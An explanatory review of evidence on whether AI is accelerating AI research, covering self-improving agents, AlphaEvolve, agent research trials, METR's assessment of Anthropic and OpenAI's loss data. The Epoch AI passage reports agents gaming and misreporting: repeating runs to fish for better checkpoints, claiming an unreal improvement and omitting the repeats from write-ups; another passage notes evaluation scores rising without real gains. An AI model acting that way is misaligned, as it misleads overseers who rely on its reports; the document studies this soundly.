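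The new system puts the task-solving code and the self-improvement procedure into one program and lets the agent edit both. On Polyglot, it improved only about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it did much better at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. The agents also added useful features to the procedure, such as a memory of earlier attempts and a record of performance over time.

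The team then used agents evolved on paper review and robotics to produce new agents for grading mathematics solutions. This worked well, and nearly all the benefit came from the improved procedure, not the task-solving code. This is a small but real case of a system learning how to improve and using that ability elsewhere. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that it does "not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The model and tests were fixed, and so was the method of choosing parent agents in the main experiments.

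### AlphaEvolve's gains at Google

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves other programs, not its own code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person has to supply instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores new versions. A language model then modifies programs from a database, the evaluator runs the results, and the best correct ones are added to the database. The search also keeps the programs varied so that one early high scorer doesn't dominate. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection, with the model supplying the variation and the evaluator determining which programs survive.

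*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists applications that include data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication, the main calculation in neural networks. Google DeepMind's own 2025 white paper on AlphaEvolve reports that a scheduling rule the system discovered recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also reports that AlphaEvolve made one matrix multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. These two figures imply that the routine took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%.

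AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so faster Gemini training completes a feedback loop, but a weak one. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, ordinary progress brings a 1% gain about every three days. AlphaEvolve would have to find two 1% savings a week to match that.

### How much depends on the evaluator

AlphaEvolve can only be as good as the evaluator that a person gives it. In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, as the most reliable evaluators and a model's unaided assessment of its own work as the least reliable, with program tests, scoring guides and other models acting as judges in between. They find that the self-improvement reported in the literature is stronger when the evaluator is more reliable. With a proof checker, an agent can revise a proof for many rounds with almost no risk of accepting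 a false step. Agents also make strong gains when they can run their code, but models that rely on their own judgement often fail to correct their reasoning.

The pattern is plausible, but the survey can't show that the evaluators caused it. Proof checkers work only for mathematics and formally specified software, where models may also improve faster for other reasons, such as a large supply of practice problems. A better test would give the same system the same task with evaluators of different quality, and control for the extra attempts that a feedback loop allows, since a second try can succeed even when the feedback is useless. One study in the survey separates these effects for code.

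The survey's sample has weaknesses too. The searches favoured recent and busy topics, and 74% of the papers date from 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check them. One person classified the papers, and about 54 of the 379 from a supplementary search were barely relevant. Chen and colleagues therefore use the newest papers mainly to show what people are working on, and rely on better-established work for their main argument.

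A reliable evaluator doesn't guarantee steady improvement either. The survey describes a study that trained a model to write code and rewarded it only when the code passed real tests. The success rate rose and then collapsed within a single run, sometimes almost to zero. The reward was correct throughout, so the problem lay in the training process.

### Scores that rise without real improvement

Random variation can make a useless change look good. Suppose the true score stays at 50, but individual runs typically differ from it by about one point. The best of ten runs will average about 51.5, and the best of a hundred about 52.5. A loop that keeps its highest score will therefore appear to improve even if none of its changes helped.

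A loop can also learn to raise its evaluation scores without getting better at the task. Chen and colleagues cite work in which a model's verification scores kept rising while its accuracy did not improve. In another case, researchers rewarded models that interpret images for giving consistent answers. The models could become more consistent while making too little use of the images. When a model writes both a program and its tests, the same mistake can appear in both, so the program passes.

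Sometimes the improvement is real but little of it comes from the loop. In one comparison of 34 ways to use more computation while answering, the largest gain was 7.1 points, at about 20 times the computing cost. This is useful if the answer is worth the money, but the system has not become better at producing the next improvement.

### Asking agents to make a discovery

The loops described so far mostly search for improvements within a framework that people designed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The two main models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

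GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and Sol had raised its score by repeating nearly identical runs. After correcting for both, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%, and even this seems to have come from existing methods. Fable 5 failed to improve performance, although it reported an improvement. It also repeated runs, "purely to fish for better checkpoints" according to its working notes. Sol's final write-up did not mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

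Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra scored highest with a method based on part of SDPO, but still did not match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. The agents had trouble making the method work even when they had the right idea.

The human standard in this test was high. SDPO is a successful, published method, and most human teams with the same budget might also have failed to match it. The trial covers only one discovery. It shows that these agents could not reliably produce a discovery of this quality, but not how they compare with a typical researcher.

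*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that, unlike Epoch AI's, had no number to improve. The team gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a model for tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and further computing for experiments.

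On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1. The agents did the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical problem themselves. Nine of the eleven collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents failed mainly in their research judgement. They began with ideas similar to the human authors', tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

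The AI reviewers identified many of the same flaws as the human reviewers. The agents needed to redesign the research in response, but they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead. Better feedback alone would therefore not have solved the problem. It is also unclear whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good paper, because they never had one to judge. If they can recognise one, developers could use their scores to train better research agents.

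Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and nearly all the failures recurred. Two papers are still a very small sample, and the reviewers knew AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approaches, but that is unlikely to explain such low scores.

Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Their agents tended to abandon attractive claims in favour of negative results. One possible reason is that these agents had to satisfy critical reviewers, whereas Epoch AI's agents could raise their score by repeating runs.

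### What an agent can achieve for a given budget

Agents appear weak at discovery in these trials, but a laboratory could still use them if they found smaller improvements cheaply. METR (2026) proposes measuring this with an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent is better value below that budget and the person above it.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight graphics chips as quickly as possible. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes in two years. METR used interviews with two leading contestants and estimates by a language model to calculate that each further 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500.

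METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve a version from March 2026. It ran every solution reported as an improvement more than 40 times, and the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their expenditure horizons were zero. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1%, for a horizon of $2,300, and Opus 4.8 improved it by about 1.5%, for a horizon of $3,300. At METR's estimated rate, a person with $10,000 would have achieved an improvement of about 4%.

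Some of the real speedup was of little use. For example, Opus 4.8 stopped training at the first check that reached the target, a trick that might not work in another run. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about half of GPT-5.5's speedup and 60% of Opus 4.8's.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. The horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if human work costs $1,000 per 1% gain, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. The measure is therefore better for comparing models than for deciding exactly when to hire a person.

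In the human record, the labour needed for each 1% gain stayed about the same as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which is unexpected under the feedback models. In the earlier notation, β was close to zero, so ideas did not get measurably harder to find. The contestants said that good ideas were becoming scarcer, but that their own tools and intuition were improving. If β were near zero across AI research, the loop would be much stronger than Cunningham and colleagues estimated. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range, and its estimates of human effort are rough.

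Newer models have done better on a related contest about optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models. The table shows how much of the gap between the starting code and the human record each model closed in its best run.

| Model | After one day | By the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
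| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 made half of its progress on the first day and needed more than a week for the other half. These agents also started well behind the human record, so they could improve by rediscovering known ideas. METR's agents started close to the record, where improvements were harder to find.

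### Why agents gain quickly and then stall

Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model could explain this pattern. In the model, improvements are like apples at different heights. An agent picks the low ones faster and more cheaply than a person but can't reach the high ones, however long it works. A second copy of the agent has the same reach, so it mostly competes for the same apples.

For example, suppose an agent can find improvements totalling 10%, and with each $1,000 it finds half of those that remain. The first $1,000 brings 5%, the second 2.5%, the third 1.25% and the fourth about 0.6%. People find 0.4% for each $1,000. The laboratory should spend the first $4,000 on the agent and then switch to people, because the agent's next $1,000 would bring only 0.3%. The agent's expenditure horizon would be about $25,000, the amount people would need to find the same 10%. A long horizon therefore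 doesn't mean that the laboratory should spend its whole budget on the agent.

Under the model, earlier human work should not reduce an agent's advantage, but earlier work by agents should. The same agent can therefore look strong on code that only people have improved and weak on code that another agent has already searched for improvements. METR's starting version already included some AI contributions, which may have lowered its results.

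*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post, gives an example from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program over two days and found about 20 that worked, which together reduced training time by about 11%. Karpathy considered the improvements real but not groundbreaking, and many were adjustments to existing settings.

A stronger AI model can reach higher apples, so each new release should bring a burst of improvements followed by another stall. Total progress may still look smooth, because companies release models often and human discoveries give agents new things to improve. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much each burst helps to produce the next AI model. We can't predict this from the apple-picking model, because the agent's reach is an input to it.

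### What a small loop leaves out

Nearly all of these experiments used the same model throughout, but a laboratory can use its improvements to train a stronger model and start again with that one. Progress could therefore stall during one model's run and still accelerate over several generations. The more relevant comparison is between generations, where the gains have been large. In the optimizer contest, Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap and Fable 5 closed 82%. However, neither the contest nor METR's trial measured how much an agent's discoveries would speed up the development of its successor.

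Small contests also favour inventions that work at a small scale. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records in the NanoGPT speedrun and found that fairly simple contributions accounted for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup, or almost 90% on a logarithmic scale. By contrast, in Gundlach's reconstruction of progress at growing scales, two major changes accounted for 88% of the progress. An agent could therefore do very well in a small contest and still miss the inventions that matter most to a large laboratory. But some discoveries carry over to larger scales. A contestant invented the Muon optimizer for the speedrun, and developers later used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2.

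Much of a laboratory's work never appears in such contests. Epoch AI's taxonomy of AI research and development lists more than sixty tasks, while a typical small loop covers only a few. Kirgis and colleagues also note that nobody knows how much progress at the leading companies requires open-ended research. If most of it comes from improving clearly measured scores, their agents' poor judgement would matter less. Members of the same team, writing in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect work on such scores to bring fast gains in efficiency but not explosive progress.

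METR's test also excluded cooperation between people and agents. An agent that soon runs out of ideas could be much more useful if a researcher kept giving it new ones. People can also benefit from an agent's thoroughness. One of the four speedrun records credited partly to AI came from a system called Station, which found that the training code had not been applying one of its settings, a bug that human contestants had missed for months.

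## Reading the laboratories' records of progress

Records that cover several generations of models could show whether each generation speeds up work on the next, which small experiments can't, but laboratories rarely share them. Parts of three such records became public in late 2026. METR reported on Anthropic's internal data, and OpenAI and then Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their models. All three suggest that progress has sped up. It is less clear whether the pace has changed permanently or the laboratories made a one-off gain, or how much of the speed-up AI caused.

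### How a single jump can pass for acceleration

Suppose a company releases a model every two months. Each scores one point higher on a capability index than the one before, except the tenth, which is much larger than the others and scores five points higher than the ninth. The thirteen scores are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 13, 14, 15 and 16.

This company's progress jumped once and never accelerated. Analysts often look for a trend break by fitting two straight lines that meet at a bend, placing the bend where the lines best match the data, and dividing the second slope by the first. For these scores, the best bend lies between the seventh and eighth models, before the jump. The slope is 1.0 points per model before the bend and 1.9 after it, so an analyst would wrongly report that progress had almost doubled in speed.

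The bent line stays within two points of every score, and real scores are often uncertain by more than that. Epoch AI, for example, gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from about 152 to 158.

An analyst could avoid the mistake by fitting a curve that allows a jump as well as a change of slope. Waiting would also help, because four models later the company will have reached 20 points, while the bent line predicts about 24.5. A jump is hardest to tell from a change of slope in the first few releases after it, and in late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had only a few releases since their apparent breaks.

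The growth of a total can also speed up when the growth of its parts does not. The writer Benjamin Todd gives an example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Progress measured by the best AI model from any company can speed up in a similar way when a laboratory that was improving faster all along takes the lead.

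### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the size and cause of the speed-up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

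The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Anthropic combines Epoch AI's public data with hundreds of other benchmarks, most of them internal, for about 300 models. Few results link the internal and public tests, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting two straight lines, as in the example above.

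METR found that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in almost two.

The confidence interval covers random error within one method of analysis, but not the choice of method. When METR varied the method, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

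The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so including those companies would give a misleading picture of Anthropic.

Mowshowitz reports that adding recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in the company's documentation for a Haiku model, to 1.9. But the added data points may be less informative than they look. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones, and suspects that they are different versions of the same pretrained models. Their scores differ from those of the public versions by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of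 progress at the recent pace.

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, then without AI it would have reached only about 1.2. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

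Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR was free to publish its main conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), the redactions include METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks and the details of the non-AI factors in late 2025. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, but was not confident about this.

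Seeing the redacted evidence would not have settled the matter either. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it showed overall.

### OpenAI's loss data

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that pretraining loss is the key measure of AI progress, because most other methods use abilities that the model acquired in pretraining. OpenAI therefore published the losses of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onward. It measured them all on the same sample of its own code, and it had kept that sample out of the training data.

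OpenAI calls the measure log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that it is ordinary pretraining loss calculated with natural logarithms, so a loss of 1 bit is about 0.69 on this scale. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. A model that scored about 0.76, or 47%, was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

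Two days after OpenAI published the data, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a bent line to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). In their fit, which leaves out one unreleased internal model, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) gives ratios from about four to ten for other ways of fitting the trend.

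The ratio is so large partly because the early slope is so small. If the loss had fallen by 0.02 more each year before the break, the ratio would be less than four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but almost entirely through later training and longer reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

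Part of the flat stretch could be an artefact of a change in tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024. If it divides the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict. Suppose a file has a total loss of 91 over 100 tokens, an average of 0.91 per token. If the new tokenizer produces 95 tokens and the total loss stays the same, the average rises to 0.96, although the model is no worse. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this.

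A missing correction could hide some progress in 2024, but it would not produce a steep fall in 2026. Toby Ord worries more broadly that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

Planning depends heavily on how long the new slope lasts. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.7. The loss would take a little over five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.69 at the new pace, and more than three years at the old one.

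### Why loss and benchmarks disagree

Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't measure what a model learns in later training. According to Techkoll, Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on scored tasks) produced large gains on the ECI but barely changed loss.

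According to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies measured loss on different data, so the change within each company's record is more informative than the gap between the two companies' values.

Neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows a trend break in early 2026 to match the sudden change in OpenAI's loss. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll describes, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest an explanation. Models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. Benchmark scores can improve through this ability even when loss hardly changes, and both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly.

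Suppose better prediction adds 2 points to an index one year and better reasoning adds 13. The next year, prediction adds 10 and reasoning adds 5. The index rises by 15 points both years, even though prediction's contribution has grown fivefold. This could explain OpenAI's record only if gains from reasoning slowed at about the time pretraining sped up. That would be less of a coincidence if the company had moved staff and chips from reasoning to pretraining, but METR offers the idea only as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

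*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, added firmer measurements. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. In one test, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A doubling of speed on well-specified tasks may therefore be weak evidence of progress in the parts of research that depend on judgement.

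Time horizons need similar care. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports new estimates for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, and finds that tasks which take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those which take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If models improved steadily, their progress would seem to speed up in the easy range and slow down afterwards.

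Some errors distort a trend much less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the estimates of human working time could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change how fast they double. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

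### What could have caused the speed-up

Five explanations account for most of the debate, and each predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | What the record should look like |
|---|---|
| Delayed research arriving at once | Slow progress, then a steep stretch that ends when the backlog is used up |
| A jump in model size | One step when the larger model arrives, with the same slope before and after |
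| Catching up on compute | Several steep releases while training runs grow unusually fast, then slower progress; no break when plotted against compute |
| Benchmark tuning | Faster gains on familiar tests than on new tests, open-ended work or loss |
| AI doing research | Faster gains for the same staff and chips, beginning some months after useful models arrive and growing as they improve |

**Delayed research** fits OpenAI's loss data well. *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (gw, 2026), points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research paying off at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, very close to the break in METR's fit. gw considers this the leading explanation, without claiming to have proved it, and thinks METR should have included it.

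OpenAI's record from before AI could do much research supports gw's point. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out no more than about a year apart, so it was falling at least half as fast as it has recently. If a backlog explains the new slope, the loss should eventually return to a slower rate. From GPT-4 to the model with a loss of 0.76, it fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, roughly a quarter of the pace since February.

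This explanation is weaker for Anthropic's loss, which kept falling before 2026, but a different delay could explain its benchmark scores. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist responds to METR's assessment by comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's public ECI scores. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up only once. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

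Coding agents were not good enough in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's break that year, but they could still have caused the similar one at Anthropic if the two breaks had separate causes. A late arrival of reinforcement learning would make the line steeper but still straight, whereas growing help from AI would make it keep getting steeper. Too few models have come out since October 2025 to tell which is happening. Both causes could also have played a part, one after the other, which would fit METR's view that non-AI factors mattered more in late 2025 than they do now.

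**A jump in model size** is the most direct challenge to the 1.9-fold figure, since Mythos belongs to a larger family of models than Opus. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview, and still needed a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards to match the scores. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview gave 1.69. In these fits, about 70% or more of the increase in slope remains after accounting for a jump. The fits are informal and use only a handful of points, so the exact shares are unreliable.

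Size can't be the full explanation, because the smaller models sped up too. dprkay's line for recent models without Mythos rises by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. dprkay thinks Anthropic may have used Mythos to teach its smaller models, a technique called distillation, which would let them catch up for a while. The lines would soon cross if both slopes continued, so at least one has to change. But some smaller models are already close to the Mythos line, so dprkay considers distillation only a partial explanation.

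METR's finding about training compute does not entirely rule out a jump. Compute could have grown at its usual rate on average even if Anthropic used unusually little for one model and much more for the next. dprkay finds it hard to explain in any other way why Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7.

**Catching up on compute** would also make progress look faster for a limited time. If OpenAI kept adding chips while its training runs stayed small, it could enlarge several runs in quick succession once it solved its pretraining problems. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. By outside estimates, the largest training runs take three to four months, which leaves time for one or more overlapping runs.

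Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute. The models should lie on one smooth curve if larger runs caused the whole fall, while newer models should lie below the older models' curve if better methods caused it. OpenAI has not published that plot, so outsiders can't separate the two explanations. METR did see data on training compute at Anthropic, and its confidence that compute growth had not sped up counts strongly against larger runs as the explanation there.

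Benchmark tuning does not explain OpenAI's data, because the loss changed sharply and the benchmark indexes did not. But the loss could be skewed in other ways. OpenAI tests its models on its own code, so training on a larger share of similar code could lower the loss by more than general improvement would.

Tuning is more plausible for Anthropic, whose main evidence is an index made mostly of internal tests. We would expect the failures on METR's judgement tasks if gains were concentrated in areas that companies train for. Something similar may have happened in 2024. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, but not on an index from WeirdML V2, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of test. Progress on an index can therefore accelerate because of which skills it counts,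 though the gains on the other measures may still be real, since writing code with tools is useful in AI research.

dprkay raises two more problems with the index. People design new benchmarks in response to what models can do, which might push the scores toward straight lines. The apparent break could also be noise that happens to match what people expected. The second worry is less persuasive for METR, because, as Mowshowitz notes, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year.

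**AI doing research** is the explanation METR's judgement supports, and METR saw far more evidence than its critics. Cotra also started from this premise in working back to a tenfold uplift. But the timing is a problem, because people have to learn to use a new model before it can help with research, and their discoveries then have to go into another model. dprkay guesses that new methods take three to six months longer to show their effects in pretraining than in later training. Mythos therefore came too late to explain a break in October 2025, and even an acceleration starting with Opus 4.5, in November, leaves very little time for discoveries to reach new models. AI's help is a better explanation for what happened during 2026.

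dprkay's own hypothesis is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026, and reached twice the old pace only recently. If so, a single straight line since October 2025 hides a speed-up that was still growing.

Anthropic's employees do not all credit AI for the company's progress. dprkay counts 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment. Two mentioned hiring, which one considered the most important factor and the other ranked among the top two. A third favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted. The quotations are not a random sample, but they suggest that progress not explained by training compute may have causes other than AI.

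Laboratories may also be limited in how much more AI help they can buy. dprkay estimates from OpenAI's data that token use by the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers, ranked by usage, doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to at least $7,500 per researcher per day at public prices. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, OpenAI could afford only a few more doublings without cheaper or more efficient models.

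Davidson points out that doubting AI's role in the speed-up does not by itself make an intelligence explosion less likely. If progress sped up without much more research effort, each unit of effort must have brought more progress than people thought, which would also strengthen the feedback loop. This conclusion would not follow only if other inputs, such as hiring or experimental compute, had grown faster. It would be weaker if the speed-up came from a one-off backlog or a jump in model size, because neither has to happen again.

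Davidson also sees only weak evidence about compute bottlenecks. A doubling of progress without faster growth in training compute counts against the view that extra research labour is almost useless. It doesn't test the more moderate view that a shortage of compute would stop the acceleration at several times today's pace, because Anthropic has not reached that point. It also doesn't show how quickly methods would improve if training runs stopped growing. Davidson considers the evidence a moderate reason to expect accelerating progress after full automation, but thinks it "could still go either way".

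## Designing tests that would separate the two views

The laboratories' records are hard to interpret because staff, chips, AI tools and training methods all changed at once. An experiment can change one of these and hold the others fixed. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that theory and statistics have already revealed much of what can be learned from existing data. They propose testing how much progress comes from data, randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers, and checking how well methods found in small training runs work in large ones.

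Patel and Han have since run a small version of the data experiment. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle everything, partly because a full-scale test needs as much compute as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford. One reader of their proposal would rather study the obstacles to automating research, such as how much data a model needs to learn a new skill. Such studies could help forecast when automation will arrive, but not whether progress will then keep accelerating.

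### Changing people and computing at random

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from 27 observations of past spending, each covering one company in one year. They got opposite results from the same observations depending on how they measured compute. The elasticity was 2.58 when they counted all research compute, and −0.10 when they counted experiments close to the size of the largest models. The second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. They also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute.

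Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly assign teams extra researchers, extra compute, both, or neither. A separate group could then measure how much training compute each team's discoveries save on a larger model.

The changes in labour would have to be large. Doubling labour multiplies research effort by 1.33, 1.41 or 1.46 under the three assumptions compared earlier, that labour replaces compute poorly, moderately or easily. No realistic trial could tell these figures apart. With ten times the labour, they become 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3. A result near 1.8 would be strong evidence against acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. A result near 4.3 would remove one obstacle to acceleration, but the difficulty of finding new ideas could still rise too quickly for it to happen.

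A laboratory won't hire ten times as many researchers for a trial, but it could cut some teams' compute to a tenth, which changes the ratio of researchers to compute by the same amount. Those teams' research effort would fall to 18%, 32% or 43% of normal, and the laboratory would lose the research they would otherwise have done. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest using AI agents as the extra labour. This is cheaper, but copies of one model tend to have similar ideas, so the trial might give too low an estimate of what extra people could do.

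Their cheapest substitute is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But the rival assumptions give predictions that differ by less than 10% for a doubling, which is too small a difference for anyone to estimate reliably. Managers would have to estimate the effect of a tenfold change instead, and few of them have experienced one.

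A short trial could also make compute look less important than it is. According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. In three months, teams with small budgets would mostly find minor improvements. If teams with few chips also borrow results from teams with many, the measured difference between them will shrink.

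### Giving some teams an older model

Cunningham and colleagues also want a randomised trial comparing more and less capable models, because comparing AI with no AI doesn't show how much research a slightly better model adds.

A laboratory could give half its teams the current model and the other half a model that scores five index points lower. In one calibration, the loop sustains itself if each point adds about 15% to research effort. At that threshold, the teams with the current model would make slightly more than twice as much progress as the others. Current loop strengths of 0.1 to 0.56, where 1 is the threshold, imply that they would make only about 1.1 to 1.5 times as much.

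That is a big difference, but research output varies a lot. If otherwise similar teams typically differ by a factor of two, a 1.5-fold advantage measured with 20 teams on each model would be compatible with anything from no advantage to a 2.3-fold one. With 80 teams on each, the range would be about 1.2 to 1.9, which excludes the threshold. Few laboratories have 160 teams working on comparable problems. They would need fewer if each team used both models in turn, although teams that started with the better model would carry what they learned into their work with the other.

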